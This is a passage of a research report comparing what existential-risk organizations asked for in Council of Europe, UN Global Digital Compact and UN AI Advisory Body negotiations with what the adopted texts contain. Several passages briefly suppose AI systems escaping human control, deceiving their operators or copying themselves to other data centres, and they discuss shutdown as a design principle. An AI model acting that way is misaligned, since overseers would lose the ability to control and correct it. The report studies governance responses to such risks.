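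| National defence | Outside scope | A reason for exceptions to the principles | A proposal to exclude it | Outside scope |

### Bans and moratoria

The Council of Europe's zero draft would have required states to ban social scoring and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. Human-rights organizations wanted these bans, none of which concerned advanced models. A separate article, more useful for addressing catastrophic risk, would have obliged each state to make it legally possible to halt or ban AI systems that posed "unacceptable levels of risk". The draft's provisions on national authorities extended this power to the design and development of a system, so a government could in principle have stopped a company from building a dangerous model.

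A government could use the power only if it had an objective basis for finding the risk unacceptable and no other measure would reduce the risk. A developer could have argued that nobody can show objectively that a future system will escape human control. Still, the article would have required every state to have a legal means of stopping a system before it caused harm.

The chair removed the list of banned practices from the January 2023 version and limited moratoria and bans to "certain applications". By July the phrase was "certain uses". The change matters a great deal for general-purpose AI, because a government can forbid the police to use a model for face recognition and still leave the model on the market. If the danger is that the model could act against its operators' wishes or help someone build a weapon, a ban on certain uses comes too late or doesn't address the danger.

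The last change to the provision weakened its verb. Under the July draft, states would have had to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban. Under the treaty, a state must only assess whether it needs one, and only for uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can comply by holding a review and concluding that no ban is necessary.

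### Severity, probability and reversibility

In the July 2023 draft, the chair proposed that states fit their measures to the "severity and probability of occurrence" of adverse impacts. The principle remained in the treaty and gives existential-risk organizations their best argument under it. Suppose a benefits algorithm is certain to wrong 5,000 people a year, while a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million. The model's expected toll is 100 deaths, so a government applying this principle cannot dismiss it just because the accident is unlikely. But the treaty has no rule for weighing one risk against the other, and nobody knows the real probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, so a government can easily defend a choice to concentrate on the algorithm.

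The Council of Europe's July draft also had a clause on the "severity, duration and reversibility" of potential risks, the closest any version came to the idea of existential risk. The clause was still in the December draft, but in the adopted treaty it refers only to severity and probability.

Neither word is good evidence of influence by an existential-risk organization. CAHAI's 2021 questionnaire had combined severity with probability before anyone could respond to it. The clause on reversibility was the chair's own proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed. It had an obvious precedent in the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies judge severity partly by whether they can remedy the harm. If the clause had survived, it would have reached at most the third step of the scale, as an idea without its catastrophic rationale. The treaty does not contain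 the words "existential" or "catastrophic".

### Private developers

Companies build most advanced AI models, so a treaty that covers only public authorities would do little about catastrophic risk. The first drafts applied the rules equally to public and private actors. By December 2023 the negotiators were considering three options. The treaty could cover everyone, cover public bodies fully and leave states to take "appropriate steps" on companies, or cover everyone while allowing states to address risks from companies progressively.

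The drafting group settled on a different approach at the very end. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, states must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. Each state declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte" and regretted that the plenary had not meaningfully discussed it.

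The drafters explained that a state must adopt or maintain actual measures, not just acknowledge a risk. The word "maintain" allows a government to count laws it already has. States must also report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what they do about companies, which gives other states a chance to criticize a weak approach. Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's treatment of public and private actors has to be understood in light of where states negotiated it.

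The exclusion of research and development attracted less attention but may matter as much. The zero draft had applied to "any research, design, development and application" of AI. The treaty excludes research and development unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many loss-of-control scenarios begin inside a company, while staff are training a model or using it for their own work. An existential-risk organization could argue that testing a sufficiently dangerous model always has the potential to interfere with the right to life. A government that preferred not to regulate laboratories could reply that the exception covers only tests on real people, such as a trial of face recognition in a railway station.

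### National security and defence

The zero draft already excluded national defence, so observers were trying to reverse a choice the chair had made at the start. The exception for national security widened later. In the zero draft, it could justify limits on a few rights, such as a person's right to know that an AI system had helped to make a decision. The treaty does not require a state to apply any of the provisions to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

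The two exclusions leave some of the most serious catastrophic risks outside the treaty. An AI system that advises commanders on nuclear weapons is a matter of national defence. A government project to build the world's most capable model could probably count as national security, as could a company's work for an intelligence agency. Other international law still applies to excluded activities, but the treaty's rules on oversight and risk assessment do not.

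### Demands that both groups shared

Rights groups and existential-risk organizations would have wanted many of the same changes, for different reasons. The table lists the public demands of rights bodies and how each would have helped an existential-risk organization.

| Demand | Who made it | Relevance to catastrophic risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines or clear criteria for bans | The seven observers, Amnesty International, the EU's data protection supervisor | A way to stop a dangerous system | A duty to assess the need |
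| Equal coverage of companies | The seven observers, the network of national human-rights institutions | Companies build most advanced models | Left to each state |
| No blanket exemption for national security | The seven observers, the Conference of INGOs | Control of military and secret projects | Exemption kept |
| No blanket exemption for research and development | Amnesty International | Loss of control could begin in a laboratory | Exclusion kept, with an exception |
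| Protection of whistleblowers | The Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee | Staff may be the first to see a danger | Absent |

The demands overlap even on research and development, where an existential-risk organization might have expected to be alone. If the negotiators had accepted any of these demands, the result could have been rated no higher than the second step of the scale, because rights groups were publicly asking for the same things in larger numbers.

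Civil society and existential-risk organizations had different reasons for wanting AI regulated and would have written different rules. In an open letter of March 2024, civil society organizations warned that leaving out the private sector meant "giving these companies a blank check". They were concerned about surveillance, discrimination and people having no way to complain. Amnesty's proposed red lines covered public facial recognition and predictive policing. An existential-risk organization would have added limits on model capabilities and tests that developers must pass before training a larger model. None of the public demands in these negotiations included such measures.

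The coalition lost on nearly every point, although it had powerful allies. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights called for clear criteria for banning unacceptable risks. In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee proposed amendments in a draft opinion by Ævarsdóttir. The committee wanted to allow restrictions for national security or defence only where they were necessary, and to delete the separate exclusion for defence. It also wanted to restore the duty to set up mechanisms for moratoria and bans, and the December draft's article on whistleblowers. Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on companies because she thought it unrealistic to expect states to reopen that compromise. The draft opinion instead urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

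None of those four amendments is in the treaty. If the Assembly and the Commissioner could not persuade the negotiators on these points, a submission from The Future Society or FLI probably would not have either. It might have had more effect on a point nobody else was raising, such as keeping the word "reversibility", because no government had a publicly known reason to oppose that.

### Signatures and HUDERIA

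The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union, with Montenegro following soon after. Digital Watch also lists Japan and Canada as signatories.

A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its provisions. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It is unclear how many had done so by the end of 2026. In the United Kingdom, calls for ratification continued during a parliamentary inquiry in 2025 and 2026.

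CAI then worked on HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The zero draft had planned such a method as an appendix to the treaty, which states could change only by unanimous agreement. The appendix was a single page marked "Under development". HUDERIA is not legally binding, so governments may use it, adapt it or choose another method.

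The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as a guide to the contexts and applications in which deploying AI could threaten rights, and does not mention catastrophic harm. Because the method is based on severity and likelihood, it could cover a disaster that kills millions. But the emphasis on deployment suits a hospital or local authority deciding whether to buy a particular product. A company training a new general-purpose model has no single context to assess, and by the time a customer assesses the model, the company has already released it.

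## The UN Global Digital Compact, 2020 to 2025

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on internet access, data and AI, based on international law, including human-rights law. UN member states adopted it in September 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was better placed here than any existential-risk organization had been at UNESCO or the Council of Europe, because it already had an official role in following up the Secretary-General's plans for AI. FLI asked for a scientific panel and a forum open to all countries, and the UN now has both. But others had asked for them too, and FLI made its case to the UN without mentioning extinction or catastrophe.

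### FLI's official role

In 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which planned a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation" that would include governments, companies, academics and civil society. Outside organizations acted as "champions" for parts of the Roadmap. According to its *United Nations* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the civil society "co-champion" for AI, though it often leaves out the "co-". FLI still used this role to introduce itself to governments in a 2024 statement for the AI summit in Seoul.

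Being a champion gave FLI a recognized reason to talk to UN officials about AI, though no vote. It also tied FLI to one of the UN's own proposals. When FLI later asked for an advisory body, it was asking Guterres to carry out something already in the Roadmap.

Guterres proposed the Compact in 2021. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the idea to the Roadmap and to a 2019 report by a UN panel on digital cooperation. By early 2023 the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology was collecting suggestions on a form that asked for core principles and for "key commitments, pledges, or actions". The form was open to anyone, and hundreds responded, including China, Microsoft and private individuals.

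### FLI's submission

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) to the envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in March. FLI proposed four principles: people who design, build or use AI systems should identify and reduce the harm those systems do; they should put cooperation before profit and politics; AI should make as many people as possible better off; and an AI system should put its user's interests first, which FLI called "loyalty".

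FLI mainly complained that far more money goes into releasing AI products than into AI safety research. Without suggesting an amount, it asked companies and governments to reconsider the balance and to spread the research money around the world, so that people outside the leading countries could work on problems those countries neglect.

FLI also wanted every organization involved in AI to have a risk management system. AI laboratories would guard against leaks of data and models, much as biology laboratories keep dangerous germs from escaping. They would run whistleblower programmes and check how a system might harm people in different countries and cultures. FLI left open whether governments should require these measures by law or companies should adopt them voluntarily.

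Within the UN, FLI asked for the Roadmap's advisory body, which it imagined as a forum where any country could raise any AI issue. It cited the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as an example of the problems with existing forums. Sixty-seven states had not joined the treaty under which those talks were held, and the agenda left out arms races, automated escalation and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This list of omissions was the closest the submission came to describing how AI could kill very large numbers of people.

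FLI also asked for an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The AI panel would publish consensus assessments, along with recommendations. If the panel succeeded, FLI wrote, the UN could later design an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. FLI gave this proposal only one sentence, although it was probably the most important idea in the document for anyone worried about loss of control. An agency like the IAEA could check what laboratories are doing, while the panel would have to rely on what they publish.

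FLI made two other requests, both about development. It suggested that the UN publish a list of problems for AI companies to work on, and asked it to consider the "windfall clause", a commitment by an AI company to share its profits if they become extremely large. Researchers designed the clause for a future in which advanced AI makes a few companies enormously rich, but FLI presented it as a way of paying for development in poorer countries.

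FLI explained loyalty with everyday examples. A medical AI should recommend what is best for the patient, even if the hospital or insurer would prefer something else. A virtual assistant should not favour a business that has paid its developer. Loyalty is related to a central worry in AI safety, that nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably adopt the goals people want it to have, but FLI did not make this connection. Loyalty by itself would be a poor safeguard against catastrophe, since a perfectly loyal system would help a user who wanted to build a weapon. FLI partly addressed this by noting that systems could also follow social rules, such as a rule against breaking human-rights law.

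FLI based its submission on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, health, education and similar matters and which UN members want to meet by 2030. It warned that AI could "derail" the goals, and did not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". This was a sensible way to address an organization in which most members are developing countries. But the goals are a poor basis for an argument about extinction, because none of them concerns humanity's survival and a danger that arrives after 2030 would not affect whether countries meet them.

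### The pause letter

FLI was much blunter elsewhere that month. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced FLI's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In it, FLI asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. The signatories included Nicolas Miailhe, founder of The Future Society, and the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Marc Rotenberg, who led the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed. His organization was one of the rights groups that had just objected to their exclusion from the Council of Europe's drafting group.

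The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not ask the UN for a pause. Its submission described its work as "fostering the benefits of technology and mitigating its risks", and a UN official who read nothing else could have taken FLI for a charity concerned with technology and development. In September 2023, *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* described FLI's work to the British government as "reducing global catastrophic and existential risks".

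FLI has not published its reasons. It may have judged that the UN had no power over American laboratories, or that delegates from countries with little access to AI would resent a proposal to slow it down. Either judgement would have been fair. But because FLI's submission made no argument about extinction, nobody can tell from it how the UN would have received one. The submission is also awkward to grade, because it gave the UN's drafters no catastrophic rationale to keep or drop.

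### FLI's consultation of 25 organizations

FLI's consultation of the same month had three rounds and reduced 93 proposed principles to five. In the first round, participants answered a survey between 1 and 10 March, which produced the 93 principles, 63 proposals for action and 68 answers to questions about the UN's role. In the second, they cast 458 votes and wrote 56 comments on the principles and actions. The third was a one-hour video call about the results.

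These votes are a weak guide to what the group wanted. The Future of Life Institute counted 253 votes on principles and 205 on actions, or about three for each proposal. It printed only the "prioritized" ideas, in two annexes and without vote counts, so readers can see which ideas did well but not how they ranked.

None of the prioritized ideas mentions extinction, existential risk or catastrophe, even though the participants included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both of which study extreme risks. Several proposals would still have helped against such risks, but FLI's staff weakened most of these proposals when they wrote the main text.

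| Proposal in the annexes | Version in the main text |
|---|---|
| Guardrails on research and development, before there is a product | Developers should follow the latest safety research |
| International monitoring of the most advanced models, with compulsory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers | A UN unit could measure AI's effects, with nothing on disclosure or whistleblowers |
| A general ban on launching nuclear weapons without human control | "Consideration" of such a ban |
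| Independent tests required by law, and stricter where harm would be more severe or more likely | Independent tests based on agreed thresholds of risk |
| Outside inspection of cutting-edge models | Kept, as a voluntary step before release |

The proposal on research and development comes first in two of the annexes' five lists of actions. It may have been the most popular proposal, or FLI may have chosen to put it first.

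Seven of the prioritized ideas repeat FLI's own submission almost word for word, including the expert panel, the advisory body, safety research and the windfall clause. FLI was therefore a major contributor as well as the organizer and editor, so the result is poor evidence that 25 organizations independently wanted the same things. Loyalty does not appear in the annexes, either because the participants did not support it or because FLI never put it to them.

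The consultation also helps explain why so few of these organizations made their own submissions. More than half of the 34 people who answered the question had not known about the Compact process, and the same number did not plan to submit anything. On the final call, some said they lacked the staff and could not tell whether a submission would have any effect. The participants were specialists in AI governance, so awareness was probably lower among other groups.

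### The Simon Institute and The Future Society

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* was more direct than FLI's submission. The institute read the contributions that others had made by the end of January 2023, looked for something to add, and chose foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It explained that developers cannot predict what abilities a larger model will have, and that nobody can reliably align such models with human values. It wrote that experts feared AI "could undermine human control over critical infrastructure" if companies kept enlarging these models.

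The submission placed loss of control over AI last in a sequence that began with bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy and inequality. It attributed all of these problems to the same two causes, unaccountable developers and a lack of good tools for seeing how a model reaches its conclusions. Campaigners against discrimination and people worried about loss of control could therefore support the same remedies.

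This answer to the mismatch between human-rights claims and existential risk is partly right. A tool that shows why a model rejected a loan application might also show that the model is deceiving its operators. But auditors have to decide what to look for. An audit for racial bias would not normally test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and a regulator with a small budget may pay only for the bias audit.

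The Simon Institute asked for international coordination of independent audits, with a forum modelled on an IAEA forum where nuclear regulators share their experience. This was much more modest than the agency FLI wanted, and easier for states to accept, because national regulators would keep all their powers. The institute also asked for common standards for reporting AI incidents, whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI, compatible safety standards, and scholarships to train experts from poorer countries. It proposed that the UN hire forecasters to study AI's future abilities and harms.

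Web searches found no separate submission by The Future Society. It took part in FLI's consultation, but the results do not show which views were its own.

### Guterres's policy brief

Guterres went further than either FLI or the Simon Institute in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact*, dated 25 April 2023. He included a fund for research and preparedness on "the existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution" in a list of actions for governments to consider. He credited the idea to the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which was appointed to advise on international cooperation in general.

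FLI, the best-placed existential-risk organization, had avoided the term "existential risk" in its submission, so the UN's advisory board could not have taken the phrase from there. The board may have taken it from the literature on existential risk or from a conversation with one of these organizations, but the brief gives no further source.

Other parts of the brief are closer to FLI's requests. Guterres proposed a global research effort to make AI systems safe and "aligned with human values". He also proposed that governments consider requiring a minimum percentage of AI investment to go to governance and alignment. FLI had asked for a shift of resources towards safety a month earlier, so its request could have influenced the brief. But FLI had not proposed a minimum percentage, and the prioritized ideas from its consultation do not include one.

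The brief also proposed a high-level advisory body, as the Roadmap had, and suggested that states consider prohibiting uses of technology that they cannot justify under human-rights law. In describing what existing sets of AI principles have in common, Guterres mentioned that systems should be "capable of being shut down".

### From the zero draft to the adopted Compact

The next text was the zero draft of April 2024, which Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces in full. It contains no research effort on alignment, minimum percentage or fund for existential risks. It does include a fund with a target of $100 million, but for data, computing power and training in support of the Sustainable Development Goals. The draft no longer includes the idea of shutting systems down or the suggestion about prohibitions. What remains of the original concern is a statement that emerging technologies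 create new risks for humanity, "some of which are yet unknown".

In return, the draft had a stronger version of FLI's panel. An International Scientific Panel on AI would assess risks and opportunities and report every six months. It would draw on "horizon-scanning initiatives" in different countries and "as necessary, provide early warning". Participants in FLI's consultation had asked for international horizon scanning, and the Simon Institute had asked for forecasters. Early warning would have been useful against catastrophic risk because a model's abilities can change greatly within a year. But the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres had set up in October 2023, had proposed its own scheme for regular expert assessments. The draft's panel is much more likely to have come from that proposal than from a few lines in an annex.

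The zero draft also proposed an annual dialogue on AI governance. Governments would send experts from their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The dialogue would promote safety standards from the series of summits that Britain started in 2023.

The Simon Institute responded to the draft in seven pages. According to a blog post summarizing the response, *Release of UN’s draft related to the governance of AI*, the institute wanted the Compact to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, so that states could control the most dangerous systems without holding back the rest. It also asked for red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, wanted the wider agreement being negotiated alongside the Compact to set out a process for creating a global framework for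 AI.

Over the following months, states made the text more cautious. The zero draft's objective was to "govern" emerging technologies, including AI, "for humanity". In the June version, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), it was to "enhance international governance", which any state could accept because it commits no one to new rules. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states objected under the silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Russia then tried to amend the wider agreement, the Pact for the Future, at the summit.

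The UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024), with the Compact as an annex, without a vote on 22 September 2024. Near the start of the Pact, states wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not repeat the phrase in the Compact's commitments on AI. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists these commitments in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. States committed to assess AI's "future directions and implications", make their approaches to governance compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". They kept the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later. They dropped the six-monthly reports, the early warning and the safety institutes, and set no red lines.

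### The panel and the Dialogue

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details in 2025. Outsiders could send written input from 1 to 21 February. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists an information session for them on 2 April, two weeks after the first draft, and none later. States met eight more times by mid-June.

ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a joint letter from organizations and individuals involved in the Compact, went to the two ambassadors within two days of the session. By June, the London rights group Global Partners Digital reported serious concerns in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the new bodies would be transparent and based on human rights.

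Two changes in the drafts matter for catastrophic risk. The first concerned what the panel would study. Under the March draft, quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the panel was to assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and keep up with rapid advances. The final resolution omits the word "capabilities" and tasks the panel with analysing "existing research". The panel could therefore lag behind AI companies, which often know what a new model can do months before anyone publishes a study of it. States have not explained the change. In May, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) put capabilities first among the things that countries needed to understand in common.

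States also tightened the resolution's exclusion of military AI. The second revision, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (United Nations, 2025), mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. In the third, states wrote that the resolution itself "does not touch" military development or use. The fourth revision, of 17 July, also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

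The UN General Assembly adopted that wording without a vote on 26 August 2025, in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*. FLI had asked for a forum without "jurisdictional or thematic restrictions" because the talks on autonomous weapons left so much out. The new forum meets half of that request because it is open to every country, but it cannot discuss AI in nuclear command or a military race to build more capable systems.

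The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The last phrase is close to the climate panel's description of its own work. FLI had chosen that panel as its model but also wanted recommendations, which the climate panel does not make, so states followed the model more closely than FLI had. The AI panel cannot tell governments to stop anything, but it can describe a danger in plain terms and has some means of doing so quickly. It may issue shorter thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, and its chairs can update the General Assembly twice a year.

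The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. The resolution gives it seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Its chairs write a summary, and after the second meeting they must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. At the time, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) used the phrase "catastrophic harm", which states had kept out of the resolution.

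### Which requests have a match

The table compares the main requests with the adopted Compact and Resolution 79/325.

| Request | Who made it | Result | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel like the climate panel | FLI, its consultation | A panel of 40, without recommendations | Several parties asked |
| Forum open to all countries | FLI, its consultation | The Dialogue, without military AI | Several parties asked |
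| Help for poorer countries to build expertise | Simon Institute, FLI's consultation, Guterres | A commitment in the Compact | Several parties asked |
| Compatible safety standards | Simon Institute, Guterres | A commitment to compatible governance | Several parties asked |
| Horizon scanning or forecasting | Simon Institute, FLI's consultation | In the zero draft with early warning, then reduced to assessing "future directions" | Several parties asked |
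| More money for safety research | FLI, its consultation, Guterres | In the policy brief only | No trace |
| Whistleblower protection | FLI, Simon Institute, FLI's consultation | Absent | No trace |
| Audits and incident reporting | Simon Institute, FLI's consultation | Absent | No trace |
| Red lines for advanced AI | Simon Institute | Absent | No trace |
| Agency like the IAEA | FLI | Absent | No trace |
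| Windfall clause | FLI, its consultation | Absent | No trace |
| Loyalty | FLI | Absent | No trace |

FLI's strongest claim to influence concerns the panel, which it described in some detail 18 months before states agreed to create one. But the comparison with the climate panel was already familiar. Canada and France had announced a plan for a similar international panel on AI in 2018, and by 2024 the UN's own advisory body was also calling for scientific assessments. FLI may have helped keep the idea under discussion, especially through its role as champion, but the resolution contains no wording that only FLI had asked for.

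The bottom rows contain all the requests that only one organization made, such as loyalty, along with whistleblower protection, which had wider support and would have cost the UN nothing. The Compact includes the requests to create places to meet and study, but omits those that would have required companies or governments to provide money, disclose information, or accept inspections or limits on what they could build.

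FLI had suggested an inspection agency as a later stage, once the panel had proved itself. States made no provision for the panel to take on such a role. The General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

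## The UN advisory body's interim report, 2024

While states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General asked the public to comment on their own plan for governing AI. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in Oxford and at New York University proposed exact sentences to insert, so their requests can be compared with the final text more closely than those in any submission to UNESCO, the Council of Europe or the Compact. The experts used none of the sentences. They did name uncontrollable AI as a possible reason for stronger rules in future, but they had written about AI escaping control before the consultation began.

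### The Advisory Body and its principles

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Body) first met on 27 October 2023, three years after Guterres had planned it in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. More than 1,800 people from 128 countries were nominated, according to slides for the Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, and 39 served in a personal capacity. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Zeng Yi, who had helped to draft UNESCO's Recommendation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was also a member, so the Body could hear arguments about extinction without receiving a submission.

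Guterres asked for a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by August 2024, which could recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The interim report came out on 21 December 2023. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, noted that the Body had existed for only two months.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report (2023), set out five guiding principles for new institutions. Human rights appear in the fifth, which bases AI governance on the UN Charter, human-rights law and other commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. The other four call for inclusiveness, the public interest, data governance and broad cooperation. The report also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, from looking for emerging risks to holding states and companies to agreed norms.

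The Body's way of sorting risks suited human-rights claims better than existential risk. It grouped risks by who or what was vulnerable, and the headings in the final version are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The Body explained that this moves attention from the "what" of a risk to "who" is in danger and who should be accountable for it, which a rights lawyer would also ask. But no heading covers humanity as a whole, and a danger to everyone is hard to place in a scheme designed to find the people most exposed.

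### Six boxes of 3,000 characters

The consultation form had six headings: opportunities, risks, guiding principles, institutional functions, other comments on governance, and anything else. Each answer could have at most 3,000 characters, or roughly 450 words. The "Risks and Challenges" box gave existential-risk organizations an obvious place for their main argument, which they had lacked on the Council of Europe's questionnaire.

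The limit still affected what people wrote. Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, nearly filled five of the six boxes. In her published reply, *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, she explained that she had repeated herself because she expected staff to hand the boxes to different subcommittees. An argument longer than 450 words had to be split between boxes, and a reader of one box might never see the rest.

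More than 150 organizations and 100 individuals replied. The Body's final report gives these totals but does not name the contributors, so it does not show which other existential-risk organizations replied or whether they made the same requests as GPI.

### What the researchers asked for

Bradford Saad, a philosopher at GPI, wrote the submission with help from Andreas Mogensen, also at GPI, and Jeff Sebo of New York University. The 17 signatories were 12 researchers from GPI, four from New York University, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk. They signed on the understanding that their institutions might not agree with it.

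The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* objects most to paragraph 29, which briefly mentions that AI might threaten humanity's existence. It argues that the Body hedged this three times, by presenting the threat as something people were concerned about, calling it only possible, and adding that there was debate about whether to assess such threats at all. It asks the Body to remove the mention and add a new paragraph beginning "Many domain experts believe that AI will pose an existential threat to humanity". The new paragraph would compare AI with pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war, which governments take seriously without knowing how likely they are.

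They also asked the Body to make the precautionary principle a guiding principle, in wording adapted from the Rio Declaration and limited to "cost-effective preventive measures". The choice was shrewd because UN members had accepted the original wording in 1992 and the Body had already alluded to the principle in paragraph 31.

The researchers also asked the advisory body to delete "by" from its first guiding principle, that AI should be governed "by and for the benefit of all". Infants and people not yet born cannot take part in governing, so a reader might conclude that "all" excludes them. The researchers made the same point about animals and about future AI systems that might have moral standing, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake.

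The researchers wanted the Body to stop promoting open-source model sharing as a function of international institutions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove its safeguards or train it to do something dangerous, and nobody can recall the copies. The researchers proposed a passage on these dangers and suggested "selective openness", in which people everywhere could use a safe service without receiving the weights.

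The Body had listed coordinating emergency responses among its functions, and the researchers asked it to add preparing for emergencies. States could, for example, rehearse a crisis in which a model copies itself to other data centres, or one in which an open model turns out to help people make biological weapons. They could also agree in advance on responses, such as a coordinated pause in development, if AI passed a set level of capability or computing power. Of all the requests, this would have done most to prevent a loss of control, since governments are unlikely to negotiate a pause in the few days after a crisis starts.

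The researchers used two of the six boxes mainly to discuss AI systems with moral standing. They cited a survey in which under 10% of philosophers of mind ruled out consciousness in future AI systems. They asked for tests to detect signs of consciousness, and warned that companies might create AI systems that can suffer and then mistreat them on a large scale. They also acknowledged a conflict with their other requests, since controlling a dangerous system might require invasive monitoring, which would violate the system's rights if it had any.

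Finally, they asked for two more "deep dives" (the Body's name for its study sessions with outside experts), one on existential risk and one on moral standing.

Several requests came with a weaker alternative. One was for the Body to give existential risk more space, or at least to acknowledge that extremely severe and irreversible outcomes call for more caution than others. Another was for it to adopt the precautionary principle or, failing that, to note that the UN might help states agree on precautions against the worst risks.

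### The requests and the final report

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The table shows how each request rates on the four-step scale.

| Request | Interim text, December 2023 | Final text, September 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hedging around existential risk | A possible threat that concerns some people | Some people consulted were wary of "even extinction" | No trace |
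| Add a paragraph on existential risk | Absent | Absent | No trace |
| Make precaution a guiding principle | An allusion in paragraph 31 | Five principles as before, with precaution named in a footnote on existing law | No trace |
| Delete "by" from "by and for the benefit of all" | "By and for the benefit of all" | Unchanged | No trace |
| Stop promoting open-source models | Sharing them is part of a proposed function | Open models are among the shared resources countries need | No trace |
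| Explain the dangers of openness | Their safety is "still being analysed and debated" | A discussion of open and closed systems, and a plan to define degrees of openness | An idea kept without its catastrophic rationale |
| Prepare for emergencies | Coordination of responses only | Coordination of responses, as a task for a possible future agency | No trace |
| Agree in advance on thresholds for action | A general need to be proactive | Uncontrollable AI is a possible trigger for talks on binding limits | An idea that several parties asked for |
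| Consider AI systems with moral standing | Absent | Absent | No trace |
| Hold deep dives on existential risk and moral standing | Deep dives planned on other topics | 18 deep dives, none on either subject | No trace |

The Body reprinted all five guiding principles without adopting anyone's edits, so their unchanged wording is little evidence of how it regarded existential risk. Bryson had asked it to delete "universal" from the fourth principle and to base the fifth on UNESCO's Recommendation, and it did neither. The Body seems to have treated the principles as settled and used the consultation to decide what to build on them.

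The deep dives that followed the interim report are better evidence of the Body's priorities, because it had to choose their subjects. More than 500 experts took part, and the subjects included agriculture, gender, the creative industries and religious perspectives. Someone may have raised catastrophic risk in the three sessions on peace and security, but the Body did not devote a session to the question that GPI considered most important.

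The Body moved further from GPI's position on open models. It proposed a global fund, partly to pay for a repository of AI models, and a network to encourage countries to share models. Its reason was fairness, since none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big models was in a developing country. Shared models may therefore be the only ones that many countries can adapt for themselves. GPI's selective openness would have given those countries a service that a foreign company could withdraw or reprice.

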